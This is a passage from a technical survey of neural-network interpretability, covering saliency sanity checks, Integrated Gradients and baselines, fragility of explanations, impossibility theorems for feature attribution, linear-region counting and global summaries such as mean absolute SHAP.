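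The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, so its maps could not have reflected what the network had learned. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the correlation of their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The Integrated Gradients maps from these networks still showed a recognisable digit.

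This happens because black pixels get no score from a black baseline, so a map of a white digit on a black background will look like the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but they point out that, like Integrated Gradients, it approximates gradient times value, so it probably has the same problem. The signed scores do carry information about the network, but a heat map that drops the signs mostly shows the input again.

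*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of such tests depend on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. In the DNA experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, which also put two patterns in one input, guided backpropagation credited the wrong one. That case may have been harder because one network had learned all the tasks together.

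Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that some explanations change when they should stay the same. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b and every input moves by m, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions. Their gradients were also identical, but gradient times value and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline each gave different maps for the two networks.

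In the running example, subtracting 1 from both features leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the network needs no new biases. The input (1, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.5), and the scores from baseline (0, 0) change from (1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), which leaves the first feature with no credit. The scores change because (0, 0) now represents what used to be (1, 1), so the input is being compared with a different point. If the baseline moves with the data, the differences between input and baseline stay the same, and so do the scores.

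Kindermans and colleagues used a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, as the baseline. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same attributions after the uniform shift, but not after they added a checkered pattern to every image, because a uniformly dark image no longer corresponded to the old baseline. The experiment seems to be more a warning about baselines, whose meaning can change when someone rescales the data, than a new criticism of Integrated Gradients.

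### Tests with planted answers

More recent evidence comes from data in which researchers planted the answers themselves. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They added 400 artificial variants with known links to height, a hundred of each of these types:

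- additive, where each copy of the variant has the same effect;
- dominant, where a single copy has the full effect;
- recessive, where only two copies have an effect;
- epistatic, meaning pairs of variants that matter in combination but hardly at all alone.

Recall is the share of these planted variants that ranked in a method's top 1%. To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes among participants. Decoys are unrelated to height, so the number near the top indicates how many real variants rank there by chance. They also trained ten networks with different random starting points and measured how much each variant's score varied, as a fraction of its average. Some runs used SmoothGrad, which averages scores over noisy copies of the input.

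| Method | Recall: additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic | Precision | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

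Without smoothing, the plain gradient matched or beat DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on every measure. Precision fell quickly further down the list. In the top 20% of variants, it was 0.24 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients without smoothing, and 0.36 for the gradient. All the methods missed about four-fifths of the epistatic pairs, but they did better than a standard linear analysis of one variant at a time, which found none of the pairs in its top 1%.

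The method may miss a variant because the network never learned its effect. That could explain many of the recessive and epistatic misses, but it can't explain the dominant ones, since the gradient found 99% of the dominant variants in the same network.

A more likely cause is how the benchmark combines scores. Reynolds and Pan ranked each variant by the average size of its score over about 33,000 people, with the most common genotype as the baseline. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give a score of exactly 0 to anyone who has that genotype. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, so most of the averaged scores were zeros. Smoothing may help because the noise moves everyone slightly off the baseline. A score of 0 is sensible for a person without the variant, because the variant didn't make their prediction differ from the baseline. The benchmark is therefore better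 evidence about averaged scores than about any one person's explanation.

The variability figures are also ambiguous. Ten networks trained from different starting points may really depend on different variants, in which case a faithful method should give them different scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related theorem about collinear features, which carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring genetic variants often do. Suppose two equally accurate networks rely on opposite members of such a pair. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each network, while a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered. (In this theorem, a "complete" ranking is one that orders every pair, not one whose scores add up to the output.) Lean, a program that checks mathematical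 proofs, has verified the result. For a biologist, this means that a variant may top one network's list because of the random starting point.

### Does it carry over to other inputs?

The inputs closest to the original are those a person can't tell apart from it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for small changes to an image that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They took 512 correctly classified photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8. Their attack repeatedly adjusted the image in the direction that most reduced the scores of the top-ranked pixels, or that moved the centre of the explanation map furthest. In one photograph, they shifted the map's emphasis from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still recognised a truck.

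Even with random noise of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the method was the plain gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. That measure is rather strict, since the noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the maps. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, probably because it averages gradients along a whole line and so depends less on the gradient at the line's end.

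The attacks work because a deep network has many linear regions, and a small step can cross into another one, as it does at the diagonal of the running example. Images with more pixels are more vulnerable, because a change too small to see in any one pixel can have a large effect when thousands of pixels change in the least favourable direction. In line with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that smaller images were more robust.

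They don't conclude that the methods are broken, because the gradient correctly gives the slopes at both the original image and the altered one. The network's own behaviour changes abruptly between the two. This defence seems right to methodologists who care only about the original image, but it is little help to a doctor who wants to apply the explanation of one scan to another that looks the same.

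Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a much more general limit. Suppose a user wants to know whether a moderate increase in one feature would raise the output. The user sees the attributions but not the network, and applies some rule to them, such as "answer yes if the score is positive". The rule may also involve chance. Among all the networks for which the right answer is yes, take the one on which the rule does worst, and let p be its probability of answering correctly there. Let q be the same worst-case probability for networks where the right answer is no. The theorem states that

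p + q ≤ 1.

A biased coin that ignores the attributions achieves p + q = 1. In this sense, no rule based on the attributions can improve on random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, linearity means that when a network adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible networks includes functions with several bends, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily meet. The question must concern a neighbourhood of definite size around the input, so that a function can behave one way inside it and another way between it and the baseline.

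Two networks with a single feature show how the proof works:

a(x) = x and b(x) = 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3).

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method, including DeepLIFT, must give x a score of 1 in both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the output of a to 1.1 and lowers the output of b to 0.9. A rule that uses only the score must answer yes with the same probability, r, for both networks. It is then right about a with probability r and about b with probability 1 − r, so p is at most r, q is at most 1 − r, and their sum is at most 1. With more features, we can build such a function for each feature and add the functions together. With enough bends, the resulting network can behave in almost any way near the input and still have any attributions we choose.

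The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a positive score points the wrong way half the time in practice. If trained networks mostly resemble a, the simple rule will usually work, but the user cannot tell from the score whether this network is an exception. The exceptions do not have to be contrived. In the running example, Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 1) gives x1 a score of −0.33 at (1, 0.5), although a small decrease in x1 would lower the output.

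Explanations of single predictions are still useful in several cases. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so it can't behave like b, whose slope changes. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it correctly describes the effect of small enough changes, with a slope of 1 for a and −1 for b. It fails for larger changes. For example, b's slope at x = 1 predicts an output of 1.5 at x = 0.5, but the actual output is 1.

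Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, to find out what happens at x = 1.1, one can evaluate the network there. This advice is sound when the question concerns one or two features, but checking a claim about every combination of changes to a thousand features would take far too many runs, unless the user can assume something about the network's shape.

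### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a conflict between two properties that people want the scores to have. The first is weak dependence, which means that the scores should stay fixed within a linear region, where the network has fixed slopes and a fixed constant. The second is completeness, which they define more loosely than usual. Someone who knows the scores and the input must be able to work out the output, but the scores don't have to add up to it.

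No method that gives one score per feature can guarantee both weak dependence and enough information to recover the output. In a region where the network computes w·x + b, with D features, its behaviour depends on D slopes and one constant. Under weak dependence, the same D scores apply throughout the region. Recovering the output at every point would require those scores to encode all D + 1 numbers, which is impossible if they vary continuously with the slopes and the constant. Without continuity, a single score could encode two numbers in its digits. Allowing a baseline doesn't remove the conflict.

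The gradient satisfies weak dependence and gives up completeness, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do the reverse. Srinivas and Fleuret show the cost with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are greater than 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores at three inputs in the second region:

| Input | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
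|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking of the features reverses, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three inputs. The scores are correct for the path from the baseline, but part of that path runs through the first region, so they are a poor description of the region where the inputs lie.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when all its inputs double, and from this it follows that gradient times value adds up to the output. Treating the biases as extra inputs extends the result to any ReLU network:

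f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The full-gradient consists of the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ and the bias terms bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ, which are constant within a linear region. Multiplying each input by its slope and adding the bias terms gives the exact output. The full-gradient also distinguishes the two networks that Integrated Gradients could not. At x = 1, both networks output 1, but network a has a slope of 1 and no bias term, while network b has a slope of −1 and a bias term of 2.

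The randomisation tests also have a gap. The plain gradient passed them, even though randomising only the constant that a network adds at the end would not change it. The full-gradient depends on every parameter that affects the function.

The full-gradient is a longer and less readable explanation than one score per input. For the saturated network s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the entire output to the final constant and none to x. This correctly describes the linear region, but a user can't learn from it how increasing x from 0 to 2 changed the output. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret add up the bias terms into a single map, called FullGrad. It did better than other methods in two tests that remove pixels according to their scores, one of which retrains the network afterwards. But FullGrad again gives one score per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it,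 and Srinivas and Fleuret describe it as an approximation.

### What attribution was meant to do

One reply to these results is that attribution divides up a single output and is not meant to predict other outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues' definition supports this, since it concerns only one input and its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues would partly agree. They consider completeness poorly suited to questions about what would happen if a feature changed, which is a criticism of how people use the scores more than of how the scores are calculated.

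The reply works if users only want credit divided. But they often want to know how different data would have changed the result, as the customer in the Austrian credit case might. A complete set of attributions doesn't tell them this, as networks a and b show, but rerunning the credit model with different data does.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the axioms. They prove that if a method is complete and linear, gives 0 to features that the function ignores, and gives similar scores to similar functions, then its scores for a smooth function are close to slope times distance from the baseline. The bound on the difference shrinks as the function becomes more nearly linear. Methods that satisfy the axioms will therefore tend to agree, and they may share the faults of gradient times value, including maps that mostly trace edges in the image.

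They keep linearity, drop the other two axioms, and start from functions so simple that the right scores seem obvious. With two features between 0 and 1, such a function equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If x1 lies within the rectangle's range for the first feature, it gets a score equal to the length of the range for the second feature, and otherwise it gets 0. The scaling gives x1 more credit when the condition on x2 is easy to meet. Any continuous function on the square is approximately a weighted sum of such rectangles, so linearity determines its scores. As the rectangles shrink, the score for x1 becomes

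∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy,

which is the partial dependence of the output on x1. Other scores for the rectangles lead to other methods, including several existing ones, so the user still has a choice to make and has only moved it to a simpler setting.

For the running example, the integral is (x1 − 1/2)² + 1/4, and the formula for x2 is the same with x2 in place of x1. The scores are (0.5, 0.5) at both (1, 0) and (1, 1), although the output is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. The score for x1 doesn't depend on the actual value of x2, so it describes how the network responds to x1 on average and can't explain why these two predictions differ.

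## Why is a whole network harder to describe than a single prediction?

At the input (0.8, 0.3), the running example |x1 − x2| computes x1 − x2. Describing it on the whole square also takes the formula x2 − x1 and a rule for which formula applies. A larger network usually has more formulas. Their number only partly explains why global methods have lagged, because some functions with an enormous number of linear regions have very short descriptions.

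### Listing every linear region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, introduced OpenBox, a method that computes the exact formula for any one linear region. For a given input, each ReLU multiplies what it receives by 1 or by 0. Let D1 and D2 be tables that hold these ones and zeros for two hidden layers. The output is then

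W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1x + b1) + b2) + b3,

and multiplying this out gives the slopes, W3 D2 W2 D1 W1, plus a constant. (For a classifier, these are the totals that a final step converts into probabilities.) Inside the region, each unit's input is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the unit switches where that sum crosses zero. All the inputs with the same pattern of ones and zeros therefore form one convex region with flat sides.

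Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers, with 600 test images for each. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's simple models were far off for coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave an image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations, because both lay in the same region.

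An exact formula can still be a poor explanation. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use an example equivalent to

ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2) − 1.

At (1, 4), all three units are on and the formula reduces to 5 − 2x1. The second feature, x2, drops out because it raises both inner units equally and their effects cancel. If x2 falls below 3, one inner unit switches off and the formula becomes x2 − x1 + 1, so x2 affects the output a short distance away. Lim and colleagues split the formula into the parts that pass through different units, which shows that x2 raises the output through one inner unit and lowers it through the other.

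A full description built this way needs the formula for every region. A single layer of n ReLUs on d inputs can have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s units out of n. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from this classical result and extend it to deeper networks. Two ReLUs on two inputs can have 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. The running example has only two, because both of its units switch on the same line, the diagonal. Some researchers would count three, since both units are off on the diagonal itself. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in use that do not always give the same count.

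The maximum number of linear regions grows very quickly with network size. One layer of 100 ReLUs on ten inputs can have about 19 trillion. For a single input, Serra and colleagues proved that the maximum for L layers of n units each is exactly (n + 1)^L, provided n is at least 3. Ten layers of nine units can therefore have ten billion regions with 838 parameters.

Real networks fall far short of this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of on-off patterns in a newly initialised network is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. In their experiments, the bound also described networks during training. For the 90-unit network with one input, this means about 90 patterns instead of ten billion. The bound doesn't help with images of 784 pixels, because it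 becomes 90^784, far more than the 2^90 patterns that 90 units could form.

Chu and colleagues report 78 activation patterns, out of a possible 1,024, for a boot-and-bag classifier with ten hidden units. But their method, OpenBox, lists only the regions that training examples reach, and adds a region when a new input falls outside those already listed. If the weight vectors of the eight first-layer units are linearly independent, which is almost certain, that layer alone divides the full 784-dimensional space into 256 regions, so the list of 78 is probably incomplete. Even these 78 formulas, with 784 slopes and a constant each, contain 61,230 numbers, about ten times as many as the network's 6,304 parameters.

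Even the length of the full list can be hard to compute. Serra and colleagues counted the regions exactly for digit classifiers with 22 hidden units, using an optimisation program with one yes-or-no variable per unit. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve a wide range of counting problems that have no known efficient solution. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

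But consider the function

|x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + … + |x20 − 1/2|.

A network with 40 ReLUs can compute the sum of 20 features' distances from 1/2. The network has 2^20 linear regions, more than a million, but that one sentence describes what it computes, because no feature's effect depends on any other feature. The number of regions therefore seems to be the wrong measure of how hard a network is to describe, and interactions between features seem to be a better one.

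### Interactions

Any function of yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, is a sum with one coefficient for each subset of the features. At the four corners of the square, the running example equals

x1 + x2 − 2x1x2.

The first two terms are separate effects, and the third is an interaction, which applies only when both features are 1. A set of d features has 2^d subsets, each of which may have its own coefficient. That is about a million coefficients for 20 features and about 10^236 for 784 black-or-white pixels.

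A network with a few thousand parameters can't set all those coefficients independently, and most of them may be close to zero, but a reader doesn't know in advance which ones matter. Even among pairs alone, there can be too many to list usefully. The half a million genetic variants in the height study by Reynolds and Pan form more than 125 billion pairs. Later methods depend on most interactions being small, whether they measure shares of the output's variance or approximate the network with a low-order polynomial.

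Interactions also make single predictions computationally hard to explain. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing exact Shapley values is intractable for several kinds of neural network, even when they are defined with a single baseline.

For one input, an interaction is a single number, and a method can divide it among the features involved. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the three terms above are 1, 1 and −2. Shapley values split the −2 equally, so both features get 0, and these two scores are enough to explain the prediction. A global description can't divide the interaction this way because its value changes from input to input, so the description has to either state the interaction or leave it out.

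There are also more possible logical rules for a whole network than for a single input. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rule over n yes-or-no features can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, which gives 3^n possible rules. A rule that must fit one input can only include a feature's actual value or leave the feature out, which gives 2^n. With 20 features, that is about a million rules for one input and 3.5 billion for the network. One early method, the KT algorithm, used the signs of the weights to reduce the global search to 2^n rules, but this is still too many for a large network.

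### Which inputs count?

Even whether x1 and x2 interact depends on the inputs. If x1 is larger than x2 in every input the running example receives, the network computes x1 − x2, with no interaction. Over the whole square, the interaction is the network's most important feature. Someone who asks how the network works "overall" therefore has to say which inputs they mean.

Describing a network on every possible input avoids having to choose which inputs to cover, but it includes absurd cases. A credit model will return a score for a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and a strict global description has to be right about that score too. Restricting the description to a dataset excludes such cases, but also any real ones missing from the dataset. A new applicant may fall in a region with no training examples, where the network uses a formula that nobody has examined.

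Explanations of single predictions also have this problem, since they depend on a baseline or on the values that replace missing features. But the input being explained is fixed and undisputed, whereas a global description has no equivalent reference point.

### Checking a general claim

A single counterexample refutes a claim such as "raising income never lowers the score", but no number of successful tests proves it. If the claim fails for one input in a million, ten thousand random tests will miss every exception about 99% of the time, which is a serious weakness if someone has planted a backdoor.

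A single input can refute a global description, but this is only partly a weakness, because the description makes predictions that anyone can test by looking for exceptions. A statement that income contributed 0.3 to one applicant's score is much harder to prove wrong because, as networks a and b showed, it implies almost nothing about what would happen if income changed. For both kinds of claim, there is rarely a known right answer to compare with.

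### What people and laws ask for

Another possible reason is that people want explanations of single predictions. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific principal reasons, and may not say only that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits. An attribution method produces almost exactly this kind of list. The European Union's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions made with certain high-risk systems. Lawyers still dispute how far the EU's data protection regulation gives a similar right, although the Austrian credit ruling strengthened the case for one.

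Other rules concern the whole system. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. Zhang and colleagues note that drug regulators usually want the biological mechanism behind a new drug as well as the trial results, so a company that uses a network to find a drug needs more than an explanation of one prediction.

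The history of the field also suggests that demand isn't the main reason. Many of the rule-extraction methods in Zhang and colleagues' survey date from before deep learning, and most of these extract a single set of rules or a decision tree for the whole network. Researchers wanted global descriptions when networks were small enough for such methods to work. Demand for individual explanations probably encouraged later work on attribution, but it doesn't explain why the older methods failed to scale to larger networks.

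### Which is harder to compute?

Bassan and colleagues compared how hard descriptions are to compute, rather than how long they must be. They used sufficient reasons, as in the loan example, which can be local, settling the decision for one input, or global, settling it for every input.

The running example becomes a classifier if it outputs yes when |x1 − x2| is greater than 1/2 and no otherwise. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is no, and either feature alone is a sufficient reason, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 1/2 away from 0.5. At (0.9, 0.1) the output is yes, and neither feature is sufficient alone, so the only global sufficient reason is the pair.

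Bassan and colleagues connect the two levels through contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose values, if changed, can change the decision for a given input. A global sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason of every input, since otherwise the decision could change while the whole set stayed fixed. This makes it a hitting set, meaning a set that overlaps every set in a list.

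In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature is in all three, so a hitting set needs at least two features. They give {2, 4} as the smallest, but {2, 5}, {2, 6} and {1, 4} are just as small.

For a real function the tie disappears, because the full list of contrastive reasons also contains single features. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes the decision for some input, then changing them one at a time must change the decision at one of the two steps. Only one feature changes at that step, so it is a contrastive reason by itself for the input just before the step, and every global sufficient reason must include it. The same argument works for every other set in the list. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore unique, and consists of every feature that can change the decision by itself for at least one input. By contrast, a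 single input can have roughly 2^n/√n different minimal sufficient reasons.

Bassan and colleagues used this fact to work out how difficult each question is in the worst case:

| Question | Linear model, one input | Linear model, all inputs | Network, one input | Network, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Is some set of at most k features sufficient? | P | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ | coNP |
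| Does this feature belong to every sufficient set? | P | P | P | coNP |

P means an efficient method exists. The coNP entries are among the hardest problems for which a counterexample, once found, is easy to check. Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher and covers problems that require searching for a set and then ruling out every counterexample to it. Most computer scientists believe these levels are different.

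For a linear model, the smallest sufficient set of features is easy to find for one input. Each feature's weight and value show how strongly it supports the decision, so one can fix the strongest supporters first and stop when the remaining features can't overturn the decision. This method doesn't work for all inputs at once. For example, suppose a model has four yes-or-no features with weights 6, 10, 15 and 1, and approves when the total is at least 17. The last feature matters because 6 + 10 = 16, and adding 1 reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 20, the last feature never matters, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 19. Checking this means searching the possible sums, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The coefficients describe the linear total completely, but they don't immediately show which features can affect the decision.

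For networks the difficulty is reversed, and the smallest local set is harder to find than the smallest global one. The local search may have to consider exponentially many candidates, and checking each one is a coNP problem. The global set is unique, so one can start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time, in any order, keeping only those whose removal makes the set insufficient. For a network with 784 inputs, this takes 784 checks by a verification program, though each check may be slow.

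This result makes one global question easier to answer, but it doesn't make the whole network easier to describe, because the answer contains very little information. The smallest global sufficient set is the set of features that the network uses at all, which for a typical image classifier may be nearly every pixel. Very different functions can also have the same set. Classifiers based on |x1 − x2|, x1 + x2 and x1x2 can all have the set {x1, x2}, so we can't tell from the set whether a classifier uses a distance, a sum or a product.

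### Looser definitions

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) acknowledge that the strict global set may contain every feature, and study a version that allows exceptions. They draw an input at random, keep the values of the features in a set S, and redraw the rest from the data. S is sufficient at level δ if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ, averaged over starting inputs. The local version applies the same test to one starting input.

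The loan model, which approves anyone with a salary or a guarantor, shows how the two versions differ. Suppose that half of all applicants have a salary and half have a guarantor, independently. Consider an applicant who has only a guarantor:

| Features kept | Probability of the same decision, this applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Salary | 0.5 | 0.75 |
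| Both | 1 | 1 |

For this applicant, keeping the salary feature makes approval less certain, because they have no salary. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that the average over all inputs never falls when features are added to S, so dropping features one at a time still leads to a set from which no more can be removed. With a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs efficiently, including a neural network, while the local version remains NP-hard. However, the global answer is no longer unique. For example, at a level of 0.7, either feature of the loan model is enough on its own.

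Using a fixed dataset can also make the condition too easy to meet. If every applicant in the data has a different income, keeping an applicant's income leaves only that applicant's record to draw from, so the decision can't change. Income alone then counts as sufficient even if the network ignores it. For the same reason, x1 alone would pass in the running example with 1,000 random points. When features have many possible values, the efficient method needs some way of grouping those values, or its answer may reflect the dataset more than the network.

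*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a global explanation more usefully, as a pattern of feature values that guarantees or rules out a particular classification. For the loan model, having a salary guarantees approval. This short explanation holds for every applicant and, unlike a list of the features the model uses, shows how the feature affects the decision. Finding such patterns is NP-hard for most of the models and explanation types in the paper, but it can become efficient when the explanations are small or the model is simple in certain ways.

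## Can many single-prediction explanations be added up into a description of the network?

A computer can explain thousands of single predictions quickly, so one could try to combine these explanations into a description of the whole network. The simplest way is to average them.

### Three averages for one network

In the running example, |x1 − x2|, the slopes on the two halves of the square cancel, so the mean gradient is 0 for both features.

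Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives x1 a score of x1 when x1 is the larger input and −x1 when it is the smaller. The larger of two uniform random numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3. Since x1 is the larger half the time, its mean score is

½ × 2/3 − ½ × 1/3 = 1/6.

By symmetry, x2 also averages 1/6. The two means add up to 1/3, the network's mean output, because completeness survives averaging.

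If we drop the signs before averaging, the score for x1 is x1 at every input, which averages 1/2. The two means then add up to 1, three times the mean output, so they no longer divide the mean output between the features.

| Summary | x1 | x2 | Another function with the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 0 | 0 | any constant |
| Mean Integrated Gradients | 1/6 | 1/6 | (x1 + x2)/3 |
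| Mean absolute Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | x1 + x2 |

The mean gradient does not show that the network uses its inputs at all. The mean of Integrated Gradients does not show that each feature lowers the output half the time, and the mean absolute value discards the direction of each feature's effect. The function x1 + x2 has the same absolute scores as the running example at every input, so no summary of these scores can distinguish this sum from the distance in the running example.

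Squaring is another way to stop positive and negative values from cancelling. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, take the square root of the mean squared gradient for each feature and rescale the results to add up to 100. They tested this on a network trained to predict

cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2X3 + X4 + X5/100,

plus a little noise, with inputs drawn from a bell curve. The average slope of cos(X1) is 0, so a plain mean would have missed X1. The squared version scored X1 and X2 about equally, gave X3 twice the score of X4, and gave X5 almost nothing.

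On credit card data with 23 features, the method took half a second for 25,000 customers, while LIME took six hours. A smaller network trained only on the features that made up 90% of the total importance had about the same error as the original. This suggests that the other features added little information about defaults. The original network may still have used them, because the smaller one could have learned to do without them.

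### Mean absolute SHAP and the φ-table

For data in tables, the usual global summary is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. If φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for input i, the importance of feature j over m inputs is

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|.

The absolute value is hard to avoid because the signed values average 0 for every feature of every network when the features are independent and SHAP fills in absent features from the same data. In the running example, the mean absolute value is about 0.11 for each feature. Shapley values with the single baseline (0, 0) would give 1/6, and Integrated Gradients gave 1/2. A bar's length therefore means little unless the reader knows the method and the baseline.

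*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes supplementing the ranking with statistics from a linear surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. The method fits the surrogate to the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. For each feature, the table lists its importance, its coefficient in the surrogate, a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value. Two numbers describe the surrogate as a whole: fidelity, the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and stability, a measure of how little the coefficients change when the inputs are resampled.

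They prove that importance and direction can disagree, using a function like X1² + X2/2. If both inputs follow a standard bell curve, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.97 for X1 and 0.40 for X2. But in a linear summary, X1 has a coefficient of 0, because raising it increases the output when X1 is positive and lowers it when X1 is negative. X2 has a standardised coefficient of 1/3, and the fidelity is only 0.11. Someone who saw only the bar chart might assume that a higher X1 means a higher output. The low fidelity in the table shows that a linear summary misses most of what the function does.

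For the running example, the two coefficients and the fidelity would all be 0. A reader could tell from the table not to trust a linear summary, but couldn't tell that the function is a distance.

The p-values also need care. Kim and colleagues note that the p-values don't allow for the earlier feature selection. A more basic problem is that anyone can run the network on more inputs, and with enough of them, any coefficient that isn't exactly 0 becomes statistically significant. The fidelity and the size of the coefficient therefore seem more informative than the p-value.

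### Grouping explanations instead of averaging them

A collection of explanations contains much more information than its average. In the running example, a plot of x1's signed score against x1 would show two straight lines, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling from 0 to −1. A reader could tell from this plot that the effect of x1 depends on something else.

Several explanations can also distinguish networks that a single explanation can't. The networks a(x) = x and b(x) = 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3), from the discussion of the impossibility theorem, have the same score at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. At x = 0.8, with the same baseline, their scores are 0.8 and 1.2.

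Nobody can inspect such plots for hundreds of features at once, so some methods sort explanations into groups of similar ones. Global Attribution Mapping, or GAM, by Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, was designed for features that have a clear meaning, such as the entries on a credit application. It drops the signs of each explanation and rescales the scores to add up to 1. It then measures how differently two explanations rank the features. One of its two distance measures is

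Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over the pairs of features i and j that the explanations put in opposite orders,

where wᵢ is the product of feature i's scores in the two explanations. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) disagree about the top two features, and the distance between them is 0.0196. The explanations (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) disagree only about the bottom two, and their distance is 0.0004.

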